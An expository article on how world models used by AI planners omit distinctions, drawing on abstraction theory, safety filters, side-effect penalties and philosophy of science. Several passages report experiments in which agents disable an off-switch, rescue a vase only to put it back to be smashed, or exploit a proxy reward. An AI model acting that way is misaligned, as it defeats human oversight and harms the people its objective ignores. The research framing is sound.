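# Value-laden abstractions and ontologies in the world models used for planning

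## Planners, world models and what they leave out

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a world model is the part of a system that represents the current situation and predicts how actions would change it. A planner compares possible actions by their predicted consequences and selects among them. A chess program that looks several moves ahead works this way, as do many robots and some software agents that operate web pages. The idea draws on psychology, since people and animals also seem to foresee the results of their actions. *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on robot control, illustrates it with a child who expects a scolding for breaking a vase. Control engineers used predictive models long before the term "world model" became common. Ha and Schmidhuber helped popularise the term in 2018 with a system that combined a compressed representation of the visual scene, a network that predicted what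 would come next, and a controller that used both to choose actions.

Every world model keeps some distinctions and drops others. A model for driving might distinguish pedestrians from cyclists but ignore the colour of their coats. Such a choice is value-laden if justifying it depends on a judgement about what matters, and not only on evidence or predictive accuracy. How far the categories inside planners are value-laden is disputed. The question matters in practice because a planner cannot weigh a consequence that its world model cannot represent.

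### One decision, step by step

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from the front door of a flat to the kitchen. The shorter of two routes passes close to a vase, and the longer one is clear. The resident wants the parcel and would also like to keep the vase. The resident is a principal, meaning a person or group on whose behalf a planner acts. The firm that owns the robot is another principal, and it may care more about saving time than about protecting the vase.

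The robot starts from an observation, such as a camera image, which is only evidence about the situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the observation from the state using the standard notation of a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has an underlying state $s_t$. When the robot takes action $a_t$, the next state follows with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The robot receives an observation $o_t$ instead of $s_t$ itself. The observation may reveal only part of the state, so the robot must work from its history $h_t$ of past observations and actions.

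The system uses that history to form its own description of the situation. In a trained system this description is usually a latent state, a vector of numbers $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, where the function $\phi$ is the encoder. The robot's latent state $z_t$ is easy to confuse with $s_t$, the state of the flat itself, but the two need not match one to one.

Prediction comes next. For each candidate sequence of actions (down the corridor, or round the long way), the world model estimates which latent states would follow. The planner then needs an objective, the reward, cost or constraint by which it ranks those predicted consequences. Zhu gives a simple version for reaching a goal:

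$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}(z_{t+H}, z_g)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead and $z_g$ is the latent state that represents the goal, in this case the parcel in the kitchen. The planner searches for the sequence of actions that should end nearest to $z_g$. It normally carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again, which engineers call model predictive control. The distance in the formula is between two latent states, and no term in it refers to the flat itself.

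LeCun (2022) makes the same division using modules: perception estimates the state, the world model makes predictions, a cost module computes "discomfort", and an actor searches for the best sequence of actions. In slides, LeCun (2026) contrasts this design with systems that map a state directly to an action and cannot predict the action's effects.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, notes that one neural network in a real system may do several of these jobs. The survey still treats them separately because a failure can start in any of them. In its example, a robot approaches an obstacle that something else hides from view. The internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and the robot may then have too little time to stop. The model in this example can represent the obstacle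 but makes a mistake about it. Better tracking would not help with an omission, where the model has no way to represent the thing.

### Abstraction, merged states and ontology

An abstraction is a mapping from detailed situations to a smaller set of states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as a function $\phi : S \to S_\phi$ that assigns an abstract state to every true state of the environment. Situations that receive the same abstract state are merged. If the robot's map records only whether each patch of floor is free or blocked, a corridor with a vase beside the path and one with a cardboard box in the same spot are the same abstract state.

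What should the model predict for a merged state, when its members behave differently? The usual answer is an average. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), the reward for taking action $a$ in an abstract state $\bar{s}$ is a weighted sum over the situations inside it:

$$R_\phi(\bar{s}, a) = \sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=\bar{s}} w(s)\,R(s,a)$$

The transitions get the same treatment. The only restriction on the weights $w(s)$ is that they add up to one within each abstract state, so a person or a training process still has to set how much the vase corridors count relative to the box corridors. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that one problem and one abstraction can therefore yield many different abstract models.

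The same paper gives a small example of this damage. State 2a leads to state 3, and state 2b leads to state 4. Once an abstraction merges 2a and 2b, the next state depends on how the system reached the merged state. The model has lost the Markov property, the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to the next one. Most planning methods rely on this assumption.

An ontology is the set of kinds of objects, properties and relations that a world model can represent. If the ontology includes objects with a position and a size but no property of fragility, the model represents the vase only as an obstacle to steer around, the same kind of thing as the box. If the ontology contains only floor, walls and doors, the model cannot represent the vase at all.

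### Why every usable model omits something

Some omissions start with the sensors. A camera image may not show that the vase stands on an uneven board. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a general limit of this sort. A world model's prediction is a function of its input, so it carries no new evidence. If $X$ is the available input and $Q_k(X)$ is the expected value of option $k$ given that input, no method of choosing from predictions can achieve an average value above $\mathbb{E}[\max_k Q_k(X)]$. Longer simulations or a larger network may bring a system closer to that limit but do not raise it.

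Limited capacity is another reason world models leave things out. A model that was accurate about everything would be enough for planning, but according to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), such accuracy is unnecessary, and finite capacity makes it unachievable. A model can support good control if it is accurate about what the task requires. Search adds to the need to leave things out, because each candidate plan requires its own predictions and a single camera image can contain hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

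Detail can also hinder learning. A robot that treated each shift of sunlight on the floorboards as a new state would hardly ever meet the same state twice, so it would have trouble learning anything general. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore counts indifference to "nuisance detail" among the marks of a model built for understanding.

So a model can leave things out without being defective, but deciding what to leave out is difficult. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* states the aim as grouping similar states without changing "anything important about the underlying problem". In this literature, the reward generally determines what counts as important. Zhu, for example, defines a latent state as control sufficient if a system that uses it can achieve the same optimal performance as one that uses the full history, where performance means expected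 reward. If the robot's reward depends only on delivery time, and knocking over the vase doesn't slow it down, a latent state that omits the vase can still be control sufficient.

### The neutrality claim

Many people would say that none of this makes the world model less neutral, because it only describes the world and values enter through the objective.

There are good reasons to keep the task separate from the world model. Whether the vase falls when the robot brushes against it depends on weight, friction and speed, not on whether anyone would mind. In Zhu's notation, the task appears in the rule for choosing actions, but the learned dynamics usually omit it, on the assumption that an action has the same effect whatever its purpose. The separation is also useful because the resident, the delivery firm or a burglar could use the same model of the flat. People who disagree about what the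 robot should do can still test its predictions against the same evidence, and engineers can change the objective without retraining the system to predict how objects fall.

Two prominent safety proposals build on this separation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with a world model that describes how an AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. In this proposal, society's judgements about risk belong in the specification and ideally come from collective deliberation.

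Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor to estimate the probability that natural-language statements are true, given a fixed body of data, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The predictor is "disinterested" in that it has no stake in the outcome. A sentence like "torture is wrong" goes into the data as a record that a certain person said it, so that the system can learn from the record without adopting the opinion. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is, and withholds an output if the estimate is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the same programme, compares such a system to a theoretical scientist who proposes hypotheses and does not act on the world to get a preferred result.

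### The challenge: an objective ranks only what the model describes

If an abstraction $\phi$ merges two outcomes $s$ and $s'$, so that $\phi(s) = \phi(s')$, then $U(\phi(s)) = U(\phi(s'))$ for any objective $U$ that takes the model's states as its input. For example, if the model merges the flat with an intact vase and the flat with a broken one, both outcomes get the same score however high the resident sets the penalty for breakage. Scoring predicted camera images instead of latent states does not solve this problem, because the model also generates those images during planning.

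Wang and colleagues make the point in terms of safety. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a safety-relevant variable, a feature of the world that affects whether an action causes a specified harm. For the same reason, a plan can pass the planner's constraint check and still be unsafe if the model leaves out the event that would break a constraint.

Defenders of the separation concede a fair amount of this. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model detailed enough to express the safety specification, though not a complete one, and they want it to cover every potential effect that bears on that specification. What the model must contain therefore depends on what someone has already decided to count as harm. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the ideal predictor, given its finite data, would recognise the relevant hazards.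 They also assume that the data and the starting assumptions are free of any attempt to steer the result.

Neither concession implies that the predictions are slanted. A model that omits a vase may be right about everything it covers. People still dispute whether choosing what to describe is already a value judgement, which is a philosophical question as much as an engineering one.

Some critics reject the separation altogether. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, holds that an agent's world model "is not a passive oracle" and that the agent's preferences bias how it perceives the world. This is plausible for an agent that keeps learning through its own activity and drives. It applies less to a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset, which is roughly what Bengio and colleagues designed. LeCun's architecture falls between the two. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision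 to make AI systems learn and reason*, a module called the configurator sets up the perception, world model and cost modules "for the task at hand". The task can therefore shape how the system describes the world before the planner compares any actions.

### Three sources of a state description

A designer can write the description by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers, where engineers know or can control the operating environment well enough to do this. A textbook example is the linear quadratic regulator. Its state $s_t$ is a list of quantities, which for an aircraft might be altitude, speed and pitch. Its model is $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is random disturbance, and its cost at each step is $s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t$. The matrix $Q$ has one row and one column for each quantity on the list. If the engineers left out noise over the town below,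 no entry in $Q$ can penalise it, but anyone can read the list and see that noise is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write sufficiently accurate models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, economies or ecosystems.

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) describes machine learning as a replacement for the team of experts and programmers who would otherwise build the model. One system that learns its model is SPOWL, from *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). Its encoder produces a latent state $z_t$, and separate networks use $z_t$ and the action to predict the next latent state, the reward and the safety cost. No part of the system reconstructs the scene from $z_t$. Many planners lack a separate safety cost model, but SPOWL's reads the same $z_t$ as the other networks. The information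 kept in $z_t$ depends on the training objective, and nobody can check it by reading a list of variables. Wang and colleagues warn that hazard information in latent states may be compressed, merged or hard to audit.

Natural language is the remaining source. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent built on a language model plays games. At each step, a second, specially trained version of the same model predicts the observation each candidate action would produce, a critic scores each prediction, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The predictions were exact for 99.7% of new test observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed objects it had not seen. Language gives such a planner a very large ontology, including concepts such as "vase", "fragile" and "heirloom" that nobody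 had to program. But the critic scores only the predicted description, and a description such as "the robot has reached the kitchen with the parcel" can be true without mentioning a broken vase.

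## How an omitted distinction changes a plan

An objective gives merged states the same score, and the same holds for everything else that a system computes from them. The proof is short. Let $\phi$ map two situations, $s$ and $s'$, to the same abstract state, and let $r$ be any rule whose only inputs are the abstract state and a proposed action $a$. Then

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; r(\phi(s), a) = r(\phi(s'), a)$$

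Suppose the robot ought to refuse $a$ in $s$ and accept it in $s'$. The rule gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove this for safety filters, which check a proposed action and replace it if they predict harm. The delivery robot's filter has to treat the short routes past the vase and the cardboard box identically. It can refuse both and waste time at every box, or accept both and break vases. The proof holds however good the rule is, so a larger classifier or a longer search makes no difference. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because if the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, it errs with probability $p$ beside the vase and $1-p$ beside the box, and these always add up to one.

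The same paper includes a test in which a planner steers a ball through a maze. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that read the planner's latent state rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The block was visible in the camera images, but the encoder had dropped it. A second encoder can recover what the first one dropped, but only if the camera recorded it.

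Watching for longer sometimes helps, since a hidden variable may later affect something visible. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which it never does. The physical state has two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only $x_1$:

$$\dot{x}_1 = u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = b x_1 + g x_2, \qquad g > 0$$

The dots denote rates of change, $u$ is the control input, and the system is unsafe whenever $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$ is negative, with $\ell > 0$. Let $x_1$ start at zero and $u$ stay at zero. If $x_2$ also starts at zero, nothing moves and $h$ stays at 1. If $x_2$ starts slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and $h$ falls without limit. The encoder outputs zero throughout in both cases. Because the model of $x_1$ is exact, a monitor that checks for prediction errors detects none, even as the system becomes arbitrarily unsafe in the second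 case.

### Omission, wrong prediction and missing weight

A planner might break the vase because its world model cannot represent the breakage, because the model can represent it but predicts it wrongly, or because the model predicts it correctly but the objective gives it no weight.

Suppose each step is a loss of 1 for the robot, and a broken vase is a loss of 20 for the resident. The short route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase half the time. The long route takes 6 steps.

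| Case | Short route | Long route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected value | $-4 - 0.5 \times 20 = -14$ | $-6$ | Long is better |
| Omission: the model holds only positions | $-4$ | $-6$ | Short |
| Wrong prediction: the model puts breakage at 5% | $-4 - 0.05 \times 20 = -5$ | $-6$ | Short |
| Missing weight: breakage at 50%, but at no cost | $-4$ | $-6$ | Short |

The robot takes the short route in all three faulty cases, with an expected loss of 8 each time, but changing the objective affects each case differently. If only the weight is missing, any penalty above 4 sends the robot the long way round, so a designer could badly underestimate the vase's value and still prevent the error. If the model puts the chance of breakage at 5%, the penalty has to exceed 40, which is twice what the vase is worth. A penalty that high would distort other decisions. Where the model correctly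 predicts a 50% risk, for example, the robot would walk up to 20 extra steps to avoid it, when only 10 are worthwhile. In the position-only model, no penalty works because none of the predicted outcomes includes a breakage.

Omitting a distinction from the model and giving it no weight produce the same scores and the same route, so nobody can tell the two apart by watching one delivery. Raising the penalty and planning again would show which one happened.

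Other researchers make similar distinctions. Kim and colleagues, whose experiments on robot hardware Mootz and colleagues summarise, separate estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the current observation does not reveal a safety-critical quantity. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but the system could not have anticipated it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 passage in which Amodei and colleagues describe the missing weight. They write that an objective that concerns one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest, and that an agent might then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". In the robot's case, the advantage is two saved steps, and the expected cost to the resident is 10.

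Omission and wrong prediction are harder to separate than the table suggests. A model might represent breakage but merge corridors that contain a vase with corridors that contain a box. If one such corridor in ten has a vase, a model that is right on average puts the probability of breakage at $0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\%$ and values the short route at $-5$, the same as in the table. Here, though, the figure is accurate as an average over all the corridors, and a planner that cannot distinguish them does best to take the short route every time.

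A planner that could distinguish them would go round the vases and straight past the boxes, for an average of $0.1 \times (-6) + 0.9 \times (-4) = -4.2$. Merging therefore lowers the average by only 0.8 per delivery, which a designer might consider acceptable, but the loss falls entirely on the households with vases, at 8 each. A planner using the merged state cannot follow the rule "go round if there is a vase". *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem that an abstraction may be too coarse to express the optimal policy.

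*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) puts a bound on the loss. If an episode lasts $H$ steps, treating each group of merged states as a single state can cost at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}}(\phi) = H\,\eta_R(\phi) + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\,\eta_P(\phi)$$

where $\eta_R$ measures how far merged states differ in reward and $\eta_P$ how far they differ in what follows from each action. Differences in what follows are multiplied by $H^2$ because an early error affects all the later steps. The bound is tight up to a constant factor. It is zero for an exact abstraction, in which merged states have the same rewards and lead to the same abstract states with the same probabilities, a condition related to bisimulation, which a later section explains. But the bound covers only lost reward. Like control sufficiency, it takes no account of breakages that don't affect the reward.

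### Penalties for side effects

Designers can't list every object a robot might break, so some researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general. An early method is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It penalises an agent for losing the ability to bring about states that it could otherwise have brought about. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, lower if $y$ takes many steps to reach, and 0 if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

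$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta d_{RR}$. With a suitable $\beta$, it won't break a vase to save a couple of steps, but it will still break eggs if it has to make an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues found that the choice of baseline greatly changed how a simulated agent behaved. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Their preferred baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step, avoided both problems in their small grid worlds.

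Suppose the world model of the flat distinguishes ten positions of the robot and whether the vase is intact or broken, which makes twenty states. A state counts as reachable if the robot can get there in any number of steps. The robot can reach all twenty states while the vase is intact but only ten once it breaks the vase, so the formula gives a penalty of $10/20 = 0.5$. A position-only model has ten states, and the robot can reach all of them before and after the breakage, so the penalty is 0. The formula sums only over represented states, so losing a state that the model never represented adds nothing to the penalty.

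Adding detail to the model doesn't always improve the penalty. If the model also records which of three places the intact vase stands in, and the robot can move it between them, each robot position has four vase states, three intact and one broken. Breaking the vase makes the three intact states unreachable and raises the penalty to 0.75, although the resident has lost the same vase. Breaking a cheap mug with the same four states would produce the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and suggest weights that a system could learn from human feedback.

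Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The penalty compares $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

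$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to achieve nearly every goal.

With random auxiliary rewards, a planning version of the method produced the best outcome in all five grid worlds that Turner and colleagues tried. Five random rewards were enough for a version that learned without a model, although it still disabled its off-switch. They take the small number as evidence that being able to achieve one goal tends to go with being able to achieve many others. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the designer doesn't have to think of the right goal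 in advance.

This argument works only if the state description records whether the vase is broken. Nearly every random reward then assigns different values to a broken vase and an intact one. Without that record, no reward can, however many are drawn. The robot may still receive some penalty for moving, but the penalty is the same whether it walks through a vase or past a box.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a larger test with less discouraging results. It used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living cells spread and die around the agent. The single auxiliary reward was the output of an encoder that compressed each observation to one number. In the hardest of four tasks, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned 111% of its reward. In another task, the method removed only about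 a quarter of the side effects. A very crude auxiliary goal can therefore sometimes be enough. But the agent observed a window of 25 by 25 cells, so the test doesn't show that a coarse state would have worked.

Tuning $\lambda$ also cannot restore a missing distinction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ during operation to obtain guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on a guessed, fixed $\lambda$, but a larger $\lambda$ only multiplies what the penalty already contains. If the penalty has no term for the vase, raising $\lambda$ can reduce breakages only by making the robot do less of everything. In the 2019 experiments, agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished the task by reaching the goal.

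Turner accepted a version of this point. In the post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, TurnTrout (2019), as he called himself there, argued that people find an event important when it changes their ability to get what they want, and that the physical size of the change matters little. He wrote that an ontology in which everything is a single state is no good, but any other will do "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". One commenter thought a useful agent would meet this condition anyway, because it needs a representation that closely matches human intuitions about what matters. That seems right for things that can help or hinder the agent. The robot needs to represent a person standing in the corridor because the person affects the delivery, but the vase may not affect the delivery at all.

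### When more optimisation makes it worse

So far the robot has chosen between two routes. A more capable planner compares many more plans, and some will score well because they sacrifice something its objective ignores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this leads to disaster.

In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ rises with each of them. The robot receives a proxy objective that includes only $J < L$ of these attributes. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so they cannot all increase indefinitely. Each attribute has a minimum, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value until it is as close as possible to the best achievable value.

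The first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher. The robot need not be hostile to the unmentioned attributes to do this, because lowering them frees resources and doesn't reduce its score.

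This may not be a bad outcome, since the minimum could be quite comfortable. The main theorem therefore also requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact. Roughly, any sufficiently large change in the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, for instance when the extra utility per unit of resource falls towards zero for every attribute. Under this condition, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to $u$ or below, for any $u$, however low, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it the robot can pursue some incomplete proxy indefinitely while true utility keeps returning to at least a fixed level.

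Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, total utility rises at first and reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy keeps rising after that and peaks when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, but by then true utility has fallen to about 14.1. Someone who checked the results halfway would have concluded that the proxy was working well.

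The theorem is about attributes left out of the objective. Leaving an attribute out of the world model has the same effect but is harder to repair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining utility by frequently updating the proxy to cover the attributes they currently care about most, if the robot changes the world slowly and never wastes resources. But the person cannot add an attribute to the proxy if the planner's ontology lacks it.

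The theorem's implications for real systems are harder to judge, because it describes the limit of optimising a fixed objective indefinitely and gives no estimate of how soon the decline starts. A delivery robot does not optimise a single delivery indefinitely. A recommendation system that a company tunes for years on the same metrics is closer to the theorem's assumptions, though even there people notice problems and change the metrics.

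An objective can also fail without leaving anything out. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward at its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is valuable only because it leads to the goal. If the proxy objective gives that state even a small reward of its own, the agent maximizes its average proxy reward by staying there forever.

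### When an omission does no harm

Suppose the robot's world model leaves out a lamp in the flat upstairs, whose owner loses $k$ if it is left on. With that loss included, the short route is worth $-14 - k$ and the long one $-6 - k$, so the long route is better by 8 whatever the value of $k$. A model without the lamp still ranks the routes correctly, because none of the robot's actions affect the lamp and the lamp does not affect the delivery.

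Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Suppose the proxy is the person's true utility with every unmentioned attribute set to its initial value. If those attributes stay at their initial values, the proxy equals the true utility in every state the robot can reach, so optimising the proxy harder does no damage.

Filling in the initial values matters. Suppose the long route has a wet patch where the robot might fall. The robot can't make the floor wet or dry, but the patch changes which route is better, so leaving it out can lead to the wrong choice. The proxy accounts for the patch only if someone knows the floor's condition and that condition stays the same from one delivery to the next.

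Variables that change on their own need a further check. In the two-coordinate system of *Latent Safety Filters*, the hidden variable makes safety impossible to certify because it grows, does not affect $x_1$, and causes more harm the larger it gets. Relaxing any one of these conditions can make the problem manageable. If the hidden variable decays on its own and $x_1$ stays bounded, the hidden variable's effect on safety stays bounded too. If it influences $x_1$ through a term $c x_2$, the system can compute it from the motion of $x_1$, as $x_2 = (\dot{x}_1 - u)/c$. If the harm levels off, so that $\ell \tanh(x_2)$ replaces $\ell x_2$, it never exceeds $\ell$, and a filter that keeps $x_1$ at or below $1 - \ell$ is safe whatever the value of the hidden variable.

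For cases like these, Mootz and colleagues prove that true safety $h$ never falls below $-(\sigma_\gamma + \bar{D})$, provided that the filter's own safety score starts high enough and does not overstate safety in one chosen reference situation for each latent state. The margin $\sigma_\gamma$ covers errors in the latent model, and $\bar{D}$ is the most that true safety can drop below its value in the reference situation, among reachable situations with the same latent state. A designer can build both margins into the filter, which makes it somewhat more cautious, but has to check that the stricter filter can still be enforced. When they tested learned encoders on balancing a pole on a moving cart, the variation in safety among merged states indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, while the latent model's error did not.

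## Why choosing categories can involve values

A designer needs a definition of safety to measure how much safety varies among merged situations, and a reward function to calculate how much reward an abstraction loses. Data about how vases fall provide neither. This suggests that nobody can choose a planner's categories on evidence alone, but it isn't yet an argument. Philosophers of science have developed several arguments about the categories scientists use.

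Philosophers of science dispute the value-free ideal, which holds that only epistemic values should count when scientists evaluate or justify a claim. Epistemic values, such as accuracy and explanatory power, help people find the truth. Non-epistemic values are ethical, social or political. Defenders of the ideal accept that non-epistemic values may influence which topics scientists study and how they treat the people in their experiments, but not whether they judge a finding to be true. Max Weber gave the classic defence in 1917, when he separated questions about what is from questions about what should be. Brown reports in *For Values in Science* a near consensus among specialists that the ideal is untenable, although new defences of it keep appearing.

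### Ludwig's argument

Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, attacks the ideal by way of scientific categories. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether a scientific statement is true depends on a choice of ontology.
2. Choices of ontology depend on non-epistemic values.
3. If the truth of scientific statements depends on non-epistemic values, we should reject the value-free ideal.

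The first two premises imply that the truth of scientific statements depends on non-epistemic values, and the third then rules out the ideal. Ludwig claims this dependence for many statements, such as those about species, obesity, intelligence and depression, and his argument doesn't require it for all scientific statements.

Tigers provide a simple example of the first premise. Suppose a zoo keeps Bengal tigers and Sumatran tigers. Under the biological species concept, two populations belong to one species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes. These tigers can, so the zoo has one tiger species. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest group of organisms that biologists can tell apart and that shares a line of descent, so the zoo has two. Two biologists could agree about the anatomy, genes and breeding of every animal in the zoo and still count different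 numbers of species.

Both concepts pick out real groups whose members share many properties, so the categories aren't arbitrary. The premise fails only if there is exactly one correct way to divide up living things, and Ludwig thinks few philosophers believe that about biology or psychology.

One objection is that the two biologists mean different things by "species", and that once they fix a meaning, the tigers alone determine the answer. That seems right, and it makes "truth depends on values" a misleading slogan, since no one can create a second species by wanting one. But the choice of ontology does determine which of many possible truths the scientists look for and report.

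Ludwig supports the second premise by describing two ways values affect the choice. One is through what scientists want to explain. The biological species concept is famous for separating mosquito species that look alike, which explained why malaria occurred in some parts of Europe and not others. The same concept is useless for organisms that reproduce asexually. The malaria result counts as an impressive success partly because people care about human disease.

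Values can also affect the choice directly, because a category has consequences. The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered fish that lives only in a small part of the lower Alabama River. If biologists recognised it as a distinct species, it would go on the Endangered Species List, and conservation measures would follow. An industrial interest group along the river strongly opposed these measures. The long political, scientific and legal struggle over the fish's status lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 mandated its protection.

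In planning terms, the dispute over the Alabama sturgeon was about whether to merge it with its relatives elsewhere. A model that counts only the wider group would represent the death of every sturgeon in the river as a small fall in a larger population, while a model with a separate category for the Alabama sturgeon would represent it as an extinction. Finer categories aren't always better for conservation, though. Ludwig cites biologists who complain that phylogenetic classification increases the number of recognized species and so burdens conservation work unnecessarily.

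The sturgeon case shows that people argue over categories because of their consequences. It is less clear whether those consequences are a good reason to classify the fish one way or the other. "It isn't a species, because protecting it would be expensive" sounds like a bad argument. Ludwig answers that epistemic values usually take priority because they lead towards truth, and that this reason no longer applies when several ontologies all yield truths. But legislators could also make the value judgement in the law, by protecting distinct populations of fish however biologists classify them.

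### Inductive risk

A better-known argument against the ideal concerns how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000 and extended it to decisions made before a hypothesis is accepted, such as how to characterise data and which statistical method to use.

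Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, puts the argument in terms of expected utility. Accepting a hypothesis leads to truth or error, and not accepting it leads to a missed truth or an averted error. If $U$ is the expected utility of each outcome, the scientist should accept the hypothesis when its probability exceeds

$$t = \frac{U(\text{averted error}) - U(\text{error})}{U(\text{averted error}) - U(\text{error}) + U(\text{truth}) - U(\text{missed truth})}$$

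The delivery robot faces such a decision if it must accept or reject the hypothesis that no vase stands beside the short route. With the earlier figures, accepting the hypothesis is worth $-4$ if it is true and $-14$ if it is false. Rejecting it means taking the long route, which is worth $-6$ either way. The probability threshold for accepting the hypothesis is therefore $8/(8+2) = 0.8$. If the vase were worth 200 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.98.

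Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, gives another example. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to an account he quotes, none of them put the chance above about one in three million. That risk would have been low enough for any other experiment, but they wanted more certainty for this one.

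Under the formula, social values can lower the standard of evidence as well as raise it. If the parcel contains urgent medicine and the penalty for each step is 2 instead of 1, the robot's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Hoyningen-Huene concludes that social values can only raise the standard, and so make science more objective. That may describe how scientists behave, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

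In Ludwig's argument, values affect which categories to use, whereas in inductive risk they affect how much evidence a hypothesis needs. The robot's model can already represent the hypothesis about vases, and values set the threshold for it. That threshold matters less as the evidence improves, since a robot that is certain about the corridor has no risk to weigh. Better evidence wouldn't settle the sturgeon case, because a biologist with the complete genome of every fish in the river would still have to decide what counts as a species.

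### Thick concepts

Words such as "hazard" and "harm" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. To call a wet patch on the floor a hazard is to say that someone might slip on it and that slipping would be bad. A resident and a delivery firm could agree on the exact depth of a scratch in a table but disagree about whether it is a harm.

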